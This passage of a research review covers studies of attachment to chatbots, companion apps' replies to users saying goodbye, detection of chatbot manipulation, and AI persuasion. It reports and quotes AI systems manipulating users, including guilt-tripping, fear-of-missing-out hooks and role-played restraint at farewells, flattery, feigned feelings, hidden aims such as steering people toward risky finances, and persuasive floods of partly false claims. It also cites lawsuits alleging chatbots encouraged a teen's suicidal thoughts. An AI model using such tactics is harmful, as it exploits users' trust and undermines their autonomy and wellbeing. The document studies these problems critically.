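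This pattern appeared in 23% of participants. Friendly versions produced one additional case for every 23 people who used them instead of cold ones, and one for every 11 when people also discussed personal matters. These figures describe changes in ratings over four weeks, not diagnoses of dependence. Ratings also drift randomly, so some people would show the pattern by chance. But chance affects users of friendly and cold versions alike, so it cannot easily explain why the friendly versions produced more cases. A more serious doubt is that most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model, so some of it may have been ordinary regret that something was ending.

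The farewells are better evidence because they took people time. At the end of the month, 44% chose to say goodbye to the model. People who had talked to a model only once had about half the odds of doing so. The politeness that people routinely show machines, which Reeves and Nass might have offered as an explanation, does not by itself account for this difference. The comparison is imperfect because the one-time users came from a separate trial, and people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

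Participants clearly noticed whether the model remembered them, but memory had hardly any effect on their attachment. The friendlier versions gave people the impression of being remembered even without access to earlier conversations. Companies that promote memory as the basis of a relationship may therefore be overrating it, at least over a month of short conversations.

Engagement and attachment both peaked at a friendliness setting of λ = 0.5. The friendliest version put people off, perhaps because it showed too much emotion or claimed to have had experiences of its own. On the same scale, the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.3, and models had been getting friendlier since 2023. A developer who chose the version people found most engaging would therefore also choose the one they became most attached to, even without aiming for attachment. Preference training produces flattery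 in a similar way. Kirk and colleagues point out that this training usually relies on judgements of single conversations, when a friendly model is most appealing.

The researchers detected no lasting benefit from the attachment. People felt a little better just after talking to a friendly model, but this effect faded over the weeks. After a month, the groups using friendly and cold models did not differ in depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. People who had discussed personal matters ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

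These results count against the Sparrows' claim that people can feel cared for by a machine only if they are deceived. Participants grew attached to the model even though, on average, they still saw it as more of a tool than a friend, and most did not believe that AI is conscious. The claim has therefore failed as an account of what people consciously believe. The Sparrows did allow for unconscious reactions, which would rescue the claim but make it almost impossible to test. In the Sparrows' favor, the friendly versions raised belief that AI is really conscious by about five points, a change in the direction they feared. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) later restated the concern in a more defensible form, arguing that a robot's appearance can make people overestimate its abilities and trust it too much.

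The Sparrows' doubt that machines could hold an adult's attention was reasonable in 2006 but no longer applies. Of the 439 people who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 331 were still using chatbots after about a year, although people who had lost interest were probably less likely to answer. Chatbots make few demands on users, who can close them at any time, but this does not seem to prevent attachment, even if the Sparrows would deny that the result is a meaningful relationship.

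Scheutz's prediction of one-sided bonds has held. That doesn't establish his further claim that someone will exploit them, and none of the models in Kirk's trial tried to get anything from the user. *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), a later paper Scheutz co-authored, describes risks ranging from people making poor use of a robot to the robot influencing them without their noticing.

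### Average users and heavy users

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a trial by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The trial is often cited as showing that chatbots make people lonely.

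By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average but were socialising slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as the season or the holidays.

More worryingly, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher for emotional dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so these are correlations. Heavy use may make people lonely, or people having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more. Few participants were heavy users. The average was just over five minutes a day, and the highest was about 28. Emotional dependence was also low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

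Fang and colleagues report that, for the same amount of use, people who spoke to the chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Adjusting for use makes this comparison less reliable than it appears. The expressive voice led people to talk for about six minutes a day, compared with just over four for text, so the adjustment removes part of the voice's effect. It also means comparing people who differ in other ways, such as someone who talked for ten minutes because the voice was pleasant and someone who typed for ten minutes because they were upset.

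Fang and colleagues found that typed conversations contained more emotion and disclosure than spoken ones, although many early researchers had assumed that a face and a voice would strengthen the bond. They suggest that people who read a reply can imagine whatever voice suits them. Typing is also more private than talking aloud.

A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), examined ordinary use of the product as well as the trial. Heavy users' conversations contained more signs of emotion than other users' did. In the trial, a small number of people used ChatGPT far more than they had to, and they were more likely to report lower well-being than at the start. According to the study, any effects on a general assistant's users are likely to be concentrated in a small group and may disappear in an average. A company can therefore truthfully report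 that the typical user is fine even if many people are worse off, because a small share of hundreds of millions of users is still a large number.

Some people may be at greater risk. In Fang's trial, participants who tend to become strongly attached to others ended up lonelier, and those who already used companion apps were more dependent. Older participants were also somewhat more dependent. These findings are exploratory and should be checked by other researchers. The age finding is worth following up because of what the Sparrows wrote about older people, though the trial's participants averaged 40 years old and lived very differently from care home residents.

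### What chatbots displace

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots take the place of human contact by having people stop using them. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Participants were randomly assigned to give them up for either two weeks or a single day, and software blocked more than thirty assistants. The one-day group made the comparison fairer because everyone in both groups had agreed to give up AI assistants.

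Loneliness fell further in the two-week group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect. People in this group also reported seeing more people in person and having more social support. They worked about as much as before. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely than the comparison group, although only 442 people were still responding by then.

Hardly any of the participants had been using ChatGPT as a friend. Most (84%) used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said afterwards that they had asked a friend, relative or colleague about things they would normally have asked the AI. Others had looked up from their screens more often. The effect was larger among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but did not depend on how many minutes a day they spent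 on it. That would make sense if the assistant had gradually become part of their routines.

The participants knew what they had given up, and people who expect a break from technology to do them good may report that it did. If the break had no effect, a difference in loneliness this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100, so the evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming. In their written answers, 42% of the two-week group said their social lives had changed little or not at all. Mood and general well-being did not measurably improve.

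The experiment does show that the Sparrows noticed what others had missed, that a machine can reduce human contact simply by being useful. They worried about robot cleaners because a human cleaner is also someone to talk to. Likewise, an assistant that answers questions about tax forms can remove a reason to ring one's sister. Bickmore and Picard's objection, like Turkle's, was about machines that compete for affection.

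For companion apps, the evidence is only correlational. Zhang and colleagues found that people who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Together, these links are very weak. An increase of one standard deviation in use went with a decrease of about 0.02 in well-being by this route. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with others in the same survey, so they cannot tell whether the app kept people at home or people who were stuck at home turned to the app. Kirk and colleagues could have detected an effect of friendliness on social connection but found none after a month.

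FitTrack had given an early hint of the same thing. When Bickmore and Picard asked participants to name who had done the most to get them exercising, those who named someone chose Laura significantly more often than friends, family or an exercise partner. The result doesn't show whether friends had stopped encouraging them.

The prediction that machines would replace human bonds has partly held. Giving up AI led people to see more of one another, but the assistants had replaced contact over errands and small questions more than intimacy. It is still unknown whether an AI friend crowds out human friends.

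Bickmore and Picard had hoped that agents would encourage human contact, and today's assistants do recommend it. In Fang's trial, about 23% of the typed version's messages reminded people of the value of human connection, and about 15% suggested a social activity, according to an automated count. The voice versions did this less, but the people who used them socialised no less than those who typed. People may easily ignore advice to see friends. Bickmore and Picard had proposed that the agent ring the user's friend, which none of these assistants did.

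### Relief from loneliness

Some experiments support the hopeful forecast. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues among the studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant. This result stands out because earlier reviews had found no conclusive evidence that any other technology reliably reduces loneliness. The paper also mentions a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion improved more than those without one.

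In another study, people exchanged daily messages with either an AI companion or a randomly assigned human, and messaging the human reduced loneliness more. The comparison was not entirely even, because the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. According to the paper, part of the advantage may also be that a human correspondent can introduce you to other people.

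These findings are compatible with the disappointing results of longer trials because the studies compared chatbots with different alternatives. A companion chatbot does better than YouTube over an evening, but a warm model does no better than a cold one over a month, and a real person would probably do better than either. The Sparrows were right that the answer depends on which alternatives one considers.

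Klein hoped that machines could combat loneliness, and in the short term they have. Bickmore and Picard's more specific hope, for people who are ill and have no one to turn to, remains untested because these trials recruited from the general population, students or existing users. An experiment with isolated people would be valuable but difficult to run, since the researchers would have to think carefully about what would happen when they took the companion away.

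### When a companion changes or disappears

Three participants pleaded with Bickmore and Picard to leave Laura, an automated adviser, running. The researchers suggested weaning people off such an adviser by gradually spacing out the sessions, but added that if the system was cheap and automated, there might be no reason for anyone to stop. They did not consider that the company running it might shut it down while people were still using it.

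Companies often change their conversational AI products. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the companion app, and some users said that a partner they loved had become a stranger. The company later restored the feature for existing customers. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in ChatGPT, and enough people objected that it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. Some complained that the change disrupted their work habits, while others wrote as if they had lost a friend.

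Kirk and colleagues rightly describe such reports of distress as circumstantial, since people who post about a loss are not a representative sample and nobody knows how many users barely noticed. GPT-4o was also the model in Fang's trial, where average dependence was close to the bottom of the scale. The reports and the trial result could both be accurate if a few people become very attached and most do not.

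The company has a kind of power over those few users that Scheutz's hacker had to steal. It can change the companion's personality, raise the price of keeping it or, as some apps have done, make it plead with users who try to leave. But users' attachment also made it harder for OpenAI to retire GPT-4o, which it had its own reasons to do. The protests therefore complicate the idea that attachment is always bad for the user and good for the company.

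### Children and people in distress

Klein's question about confidants has become more urgent, although phones have so far mattered more than toys. Zhang and colleagues cite a nationally representative 2025 survey by Robb and Mann, in which roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half did so at least a few times a month. These figures don't measure how many teenagers confide in a companion, and one who plays a fantasy game with a chatbot is in a different position from one who tells it about being bullied.

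Klein also asked whether a machine that soothes a child would hinder the child's social skills. This is untested. Kirk's participants were adults and Fang's averaged 40, and their results may not apply to children, who are still learning how to make up after a quarrel. Some toys now contain language models and can answer a small child in ways a Furby could not. A four-year-old may also believe that the toy cares, so the Sparrows' argument about deception, which fails for most adults, could well apply to young children.

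No one has tested Klein's fear that automated kindness would dull people's response to human kindness. Fang and colleagues found that participants who saw the chatbot as more concerned about them socialised slightly more with other people. This gives little reason to think they had lost interest in human company, but it was an exploratory correlation. A proper test would measure how much comfort people take from a friend before and after several months of using a chatbot.

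The most serious concern is for people already in distress. Researchers can learn little about them from averages across healthy volunteers, and cannot ethically assign a suicidal teenager to four weeks with an untested companion. Kirk and colleagues point to reports of mental health crises among users and to lawsuits that followed the deaths of young people, and conclude that some vulnerable users can be harmed.

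In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into a harmful dependence. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, without deciding whether her allegations were true. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury heard the case. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and come between him and his family. OpenAI denied responsibility that November.

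These are allegations, and a settlement does not prove them. Even a complete record of the conversations could not establish what would have happened without the chatbot, because a young person in despair may both talk to it more and be in more danger for other reasons. But it can show how the chatbot replied when someone told it they wanted to die, and whether it directed them to a person who could help. A company can be at fault for a bad reply even if nobody can prove that a better one would have saved a life.

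## How comfort keeps users engaged, and whether they notice

Companies have commercial reasons to care how a machine replies to an unhappy user. In her 2000 paper, Picard mentions a colleague whose employer, a large computer firm, had studied which customers were most likely to buy its computers again. Customers who had run into problems and received good support were more likely to do so than those who had had no problems. Picard found this disturbing because companies were already rushing out products that were "barely 80 percent debugged", and the study was evidence that a fault could be good for sales if it was handled well. Her own group had just found that a few sympathetic lines on a screen could keep frustrated people playing a dull game.

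### Picard's rule and her exception

Picard said that computers could manipulate customers' feelings, but she thought this would probably not work repeatedly. If a human service agent kept listening and sympathising but never did anything about the problem, "the customer would wise up quickly", and she expected the same with a machine.

Suppose a woman's internet connection fails every few days. The first time, the provider's chatbot tells her how maddening that must be when she is trying to work. She feels better, partly because sympathy from a service agent normally means that help is coming. By the fourth time, she has learned that the chatbot's sympathy doesn't mean this, and the same words may annoy her more than silence would. She doesn't need to know anything about chatbots to notice, because she only has to compare what it tells her with the state of her connection.

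Picard thought the support might still be effective in one case, where the agent acted as a friend who supports the customer without solving her problems. If a friend listens to the customer complain about her provider and the connection drops again, the friend has not let her down, because nobody expected the friend to repair it. Picard did not think this "virtual friend" technology would be ready for commercial use soon, and wrote that it raised many other concerns, which she did not list.

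### Klein's "computational Prozac"

Klein was less confident that customers would protect themselves. Frustration is unpleasant, but it gives people the energy to overcome its cause. A program that removes it too early might act as "computational Prozac", in Klein's phrase. A customer who has bought a badly designed system may need her anger to confront the company and demand her money back. If a program calms her first, the company receives fewer complaints and has less reason to improve the system. Klein could also imagine politicians using such programs on disgruntled voters.

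People may enjoy being manipulated this way. The woman with the failing connection would feel better after the conversation and might never claim the refund her provider owes her.

Klein answered his own objection by arguing that people are experts in social relationships and would soon see through an empty apology. A manufacturer that followed each poor product with a wonderful apology would get a reputation for trying to "pull a fast one". This argument is close to Picard's rule. But Klein also thought that such a company might lose its customers' trust more slowly than one that never apologised, and that better programs might put off their disillusionment almost indefinitely. He left open whether his own program would work on anyone a second time.

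Klein had recommended something rather similar in the previous chapter of the thesis. Microsoft had released Windows NT with serious errors and later issued updates to fix them. Klein suggested that the updates could include a program like his, which would apologise, sympathise and, with the user's permission, send the user's comments to the company. Someone at Microsoft would then write back. He expected users to feel warmly towards the company and forgive its later mistakes more easily. Unlike computational Prozac, the update repairs the fault and the complaint reaches somebody. Users can check for themselves that the fault is fixed, but they mostly have to trust that the complaint reaches somebody.

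Klein was also troubled that nothing in his participants' questionnaire answers suggested they knew the program's support had influenced them. He called this a possible means of "a kind of mind control". His evidence was weak, because he had hidden the program's purpose from the participants and they had little reason to mention it.

### Sympathetic customer service

Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, studied sympathy in a setting much like the one Picard had in mind. They asked 30 people, mainly friends and relatives, to imagine a computer problem, such as Word crashing whenever they opened it, and to seek help from a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. For 14 participants, software estimated the emotion in each message and gave the chatbot a tone to use. The other 16 used a chatbot instructed to remain stoic and stick to the problem.

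Two-thirds of the participants said the chatbot had solved their problem, with no significant difference between the groups. Their negative feelings also fell by similar amounts. But people trusted the emotion-sensitive chatbot more (4.1 against 3.1 on a five-point scale), thought it more knowledgeable and were more willing to use it again (4.4 against 3.3).

This was a pilot study for a university course on affective computing, and such a small sample can produce misleading results. If larger studies confirm the finding, it should worry anyone who shares Klein's concern, because a company could improve its reputation by changing only its chatbot's tone.

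Other research suggests that sympathy has limited influence on customers. In the simulated service chats of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), where people believed they were dealing with an autonomous system, apologies and expressions of empathy seemed to have little emotional effect. Poorly chosen replies were associated with more anger, annoyance and disappointment, which the study interprets as a sign of unmet needs. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by machines, cites a finding that financial compensation makes customers considerably more willing to buy again. The review's explanation is that the money, unlike an apology alone, pays for a second attempt and is evidence that the company would compensate them again.

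These findings fit Picard's rule, but the rule is untested for today's customer-service chatbots. The findings concern single conversations or single failures, while the rule is about the fourth or fifth time a company offers sympathy and no remedy. Compensation may also work well even if sympathy never wears out, so its success would not confirm the rule.

The evidence on pacification is even thinner, since none of these studies counted complaints, refund claims or cancelled contracts. An internet provider could test for it cheaply by randomly giving customers with the same unresolved fault either a sympathetic chatbot or a plain one, then counting how many, over the next six months, claimed the money it owed them. But a provider that found a large effect would have little reason to publish it.

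The effect could also be the opposite. Klein thought that shy people, who dread confronting a service representative, might be more willing to complain to a machine. He wanted companies to offer such a service alongside a human one.

### The virtual friend as a product

Picard's virtual friend was not close in 2000, as she said, but it is now an ordinary product. Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that the companion apps Chai and Replika have millions of active users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes talking stuffed animals, built around a language model, for children as young as three.

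Her exception has partly held. Zhang and colleagues' survey showed that people do keep returning to programs that listen and solve nothing. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendly model became less appealing and did less to make people feel better, though its support still brought them back.

This result casts doubt on Picard's reasoning, which assumed that people would turn away from comfort that no longer helped them. Companies whose companion apps earn more when people talk for longer have a reason to keep users from turning away, and their best opportunity comes when a user is about to leave.

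### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when users leave a conversation. Many people just close the app, but Harvard reports that between 11% and 20% of users, depending on the data set, say goodbye first. On some apps, people do so more than half the time after longer conversations. Saying goodbye gives the app advance notice that they are leaving.

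The researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six companion apps. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. The apps and their replies were real, but the researchers sent all 1,200 of the farewells that the study's summary describes as real.

The study found six manipulative tactics in chatbots' replies to users who said goodbye. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" The next most common were implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot and pressing the user to answer a question. Some replies offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie the user had not seen yet. The study calls this tactic fear of missing out. Others described physically holding the user back, and a few ignored the goodbye.

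At least one tactic appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. These five apps average 37%, the study's widely quoted figure. That figure excludes the sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental health and wellness and produced no manipulative replies. Across all 1,200 replies, the share was 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues do not explain why the apps reply this way, but they list several possibilities, including instructions from developers and unplanned effects of training. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may be possessive because their creators intended it. Flourish does show, however, that a companion app can let people leave.

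### What keeps people talking

To measure the effect of these tactics, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Each person then said goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative messages from the audit. People could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a brief exchange from a fictional company's app. They rated on 100-point scales how likely they would be to consider giving up the app and to criticise it to others.

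| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Would give up the app | Would criticise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Hurt by the user's leaving | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The study's best-known result, that manipulative farewells increase engagement by up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages sent by people in the group that received the fear-of-missing-out tactic. The increase is so large mainly because hardly anyone replies to an ordinary goodbye. In absolute terms, the tactic added about 80 seconds and three or four messages.

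Participants also said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so some may have been in no hurry. A user might be harder to delay if they had to get up at six, or easier if they had talked to the same companion every night for a year. A further experiment, with 1,160 people, found that fear of missing out worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so its effect does not seem to depend on an existing bond.

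The message in that group, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," works by making people curious. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after the farewell, and everyone who received this message showed curiosity, often by asking what the one more thing was. In the further experiment, the message raised people's curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but did not increase their enjoyment. This is the best evidence that the tactic is manipulative, since people stayed without expecting to have a better time.

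The trick should also become less effective with repetition. Someone who stays to hear one more thing and finds it was nothing much should be less curious the next night. This would follow from Picard's rule, but each participant received the message only once, so the study could not test it.

Anger had a different effect. Angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words but did not stay longer. They seemed to be telling the chatbot off before they left. One person wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Klein had thought of anger as helping customers act against a company. In this experiment, people directed some of their anger at the chatbot, and a company that counted messages would have recorded their arguing as engagement.

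Many participants stayed polite even when the chatbot was not, as Reeves and Nass would have expected. Of the conversations the researchers read, 43% contained a courteous reply, and one person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to come back after 8 p.m. Three-quarters of these people also repeated that they wanted to leave.

Sherry Turkle worried about machines that ask to be looked after. She thought they press "Darwinian buttons", our instincts to nurture and care, an idea that Karpas (2026) traces to the 1990s in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*. Tamagotchis, toys that died if their owners neglected them, were an early example. A reply such as "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" seems to press the same buttons. This was one of the more common kinds of reply in the audit, but it was the least effective of the five in the experiment. The researchers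 also detected no effect of guilt on how long people stayed. Guilt probably requires a relationship, which people don't form in 15 minutes, so Turkle's idea has not yet been fairly tested on long-term users.

### What the tactics cost a company

The crudest tactics do the most damage to the company that uses them. People who read the messages about restraint or hurt feelings were much more inclined to give up the app and warn others about it. They were also more inclined to say the company deserved to be sued, although the average was only 37 out of 100 even for restraint, compared with 17 for an ordinary goodbye. Messages that appealed to fear of missing out did the company no detectable damage on any of these measures.

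A company that tried every tactic and kept only those that prolonged conversations without driving users away would therefore end up with the one people object to least, even if nobody decided to manipulate people more subtly. However, these ratings are only stated intentions about a hypothetical app, and people often keep using products they say they would abandon.

When asked to judge the messages, readers in De Freitas's research rated all five tactics, including fear of missing out, as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting manipulation through fear of missing out, but these ratings suggest they can notice it when asked. They did not hold that tactic against the company. Noticing manipulation may still help. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, reports that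 curiosity was less effective at keeping people talking when they suspected a manipulative intention.

### Whether people notice manipulation in conversation

People recognise some kinds of manipulation much more easily than others. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people, most of them students, 11 pairs of chatbot replies. One reply in each pair contained a manipulative tactic, and the interviewer asked whether anything in either felt manipulative or deceptive. Of the 34, 31 objected to a role-play that turned sexual with a 14-year-old, and just as many objected to unrequested product recommendations. Only 19 recognised padding (making an answer needlessly long), and 17 recognised excessive flattery.

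Participants tended to notice replies that broke an obvious social rule or got in the way of what they wanted, but they often missed tactics that resembled ordinary chatbot politeness. People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly were not clearly better at noticing tactics. Some who recognised a tactic liked it anyway because they found it comforting or entertaining.

These results probably overstate how much people notice in ordinary use, since the interviewer had asked participants to look for manipulation and had put a harmless reply beside each manipulative one. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) instead had 150 participants plan a trip and research a work presentation in live conversations with a chatbot that used several manipulative tactics. Participants could flag any reply that seemed suspect, but four-fifths never flagged a manipulative one.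 They flagged only 4% of the flattering replies and followed the chatbot's recommendation 77% of the time when it came with flattery. They flagged 14% of the replies in which the chatbot implied it had human feelings or experiences, but still followed the recommendation 73% of the time.

Flagging a reply takes effort, so some participants may have noticed more than they reported. The chatbot also did not always produce the tactic the researchers had planned, so some unflagged replies may not have been manipulative. Even so, such low figures are hard to explain if most participants noticed the manipulation.

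Noticing manipulation and resisting it were partly separate. Some participants received a short warning whenever software detected a manipulative reply. They followed 54% of the chatbot's steered recommendations, compared with 72% for people without warnings, but they did not flag significantly more replies. People who were better at spotting misinformation flagged more replies but followed the recommendations about as often as everyone else.

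Better evidence than Klein had therefore supports his suspicion that emotional influence can escape people's attention. This does not refute Picard, because the customers she described did not need to recognise a tactic. The woman with the failing connection only has to notice that her internet is still down. Someone who talks to an AI companion about feeling lonely has no comparable check, because there is no fault for the companion to repair.

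Reminding users that a chatbot is a machine does not help them notice its influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants who saw no such reminder still knew they had been talking to an AI. However, a notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did make it less persuasive.

A more detailed warning might work better, but someone has to detect the manipulation first. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that names the tactic in a chatbot's reply, highlights the words that use it and explains what the chatbot may be trying to achieve. They tested it on 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards risky financial decisions. Those who used the interface shifted their beliefs 78% less in the chatbot's direction.

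In an early trial, the chatbot's tactics were so blatant that people noticed them without help, and many lost interest in the explanations. The researchers made the tactics subtler for the main experiment, but then had difficulty identifying them themselves. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels matched theirs hardly better than chance. The interface worked because the chatbot had to record which tactic it would use before writing each reply and the researchers could read that record, whereas users of commercial companion apps see only the conversation.

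## How conversational systems change beliefs and purchases

Once a system has someone's attention, the company that runs it can use the conversation to change what that person buys or believes. Near the end of their 2005 article, Bickmore and Picard wrote that an agent that earned people's trust over time could give marketers a more potent means of persuasion than passive advertising. They also noted that close relationships help people settle what to believe, what to value and how to feel. If people came to rely on agents for this, they wrote, the agents could become a significant source of manipulation and "possibly even control over individuals".

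The prediction about marketing can be tested fairly easily by comparing a trusted agent with an advertisement. The prediction about control concerns people who have let an agent shape their judgement, perhaps over years, and it could come true even if nobody is selling anything.

Bickmore and Picard also described a limit, based on the elaboration likelihood model from social psychology. According to this theory, people are strongly influenced by how likeable and trustworthy a source of advice seems when a decision matters little to them, but little or not at all when it matters a lot. On this theory, a friendly agent would be better at selling toothpaste than houses.

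They still expected relational agents to work as salespeople, and cited surveys of 1,200 customers. Customers who expected to deal with the same employee again reported more trust, and were more willing to recommend that employee, than those who dealt with a different employee of the same firm each time. A human salesperson can get to know only so many customers, but a single agent can be familiar to all of them. The article's own experiment gave mixed support, since people trusted the relational version of Laura more but did not exercise more.

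### Persuasion as a design goal

By 2005, some researchers were studying how to build persuasive machines. Fogg had named the field "captology", from "computers as persuasive technologies", and in a 1998 paper he made ethics one of five perspectives on it.

A year later, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, imagined home financial planning software that persuades people to invest in the stock market, which then crashes and ruins them. The software's makers may have given honest advice that turned out badly. In a subtler version, the makers have arranged with certain companies to promote their stock, which gives them an interest that their users do not share.

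The test in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* is whether designers would accept the same persuasion themselves. This rules out pushing shares for a hidden commission, since hardly any designer would want their own savings invested that way. The test is less useful when designers believe in what they are promoting. Someone who builds a chatbot to win votes for her own party would readily accept its persuasion because she already agrees with it.

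The test also assumes that designers know what their product will persuade people to do. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) audited five language models in everyday conversations that did not necessarily call for persuasion. The models used persuasive techniques in nearly all of these conversations, mostly appeals to logic and numbers, with more appeals to emotion when the subject was mental health. Nobody had decided what these models should persuade people of, so no designer could have applied the test in advance.

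### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a woman has talked to a companion app every evening for a year, and it persuades her to change her energy supplier. It may have given her a lot of information about tariffs, chosen arguments to suit her because it knows she works from home, or made her anxious about the coming winter. Or she may trust it, and would have ignored the same words from a stranger. All four causes could be at work in one conversation, and someone reading the transcript could not tell which of them mattered.

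An experiment can separate the effects of information, tailoring, emotional appeal and relationship by varying one at random and keeping the others as constant as possible. To test information, researchers tell a model to support its arguments with facts in some conversations and not in others, or they limit how much it can write. To test tailoring, they give the model personal details about some participants and withhold them for others. To test emotional appeal, they instruct it to arouse guilt, fear or hope. To test a relationship, they need the same model to make the same case to people who have used it for weeks and to people who are new to it. The last experiment is much slower and more expensive than the others, which is probably why it is so rare.

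*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and how closely it tailored its answers to the user's situation. Both changes also affected the length and readability of the answers, so the analysis could not fully separate the effects of warmth and tailoring from those of length and readability. Neither warmth nor tailoring had a significant effect on trust.

### Persuasion by abundant argument

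The largest study of political persuasion by chatbots found that information mattered most. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers had told the model which view to promote and assigned it one of eight strategies at random.

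Providing facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that human campaigners use did worse than the plain instruction. One was moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and talks about personal experience. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

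Both models were more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, GPT-4o by 41% and GPT-4.5 by 52%. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

This persuasion came with some loss of accuracy. About 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the researchers told it to use information and 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of true ones that support its argument.

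The researchers also trained a program to predict which of several possible replies would most change a person's mind, and had the chatbots send that reply. This method resembles preference training, except that the program predicts persuasion instead of approval. It raised the persuasiveness of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Small groups with modest budgets could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large AI company's permission.

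In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions and were paid to prepare. The models moved opinions by about 14 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the canvassers by 6.9. None of the 275 people tested in the main experiments did better than the models, even though 43 of the debaters returned for a second round after about eight hours of coaching on how the AI had beaten them.

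The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models reply at the debaters' speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. This is the best evidence that quantity gives the models their advantage, but it is imperfect because people also felt less understood by the slower models. That drop was a little over half as large as the drop in their opinion of the arguments.

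Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. Making more claims than anyone has time to check may therefore bypass a person's judgement as effectively as flattery does, but it would be a different kind of manipulation because it doesn't work through feelings.

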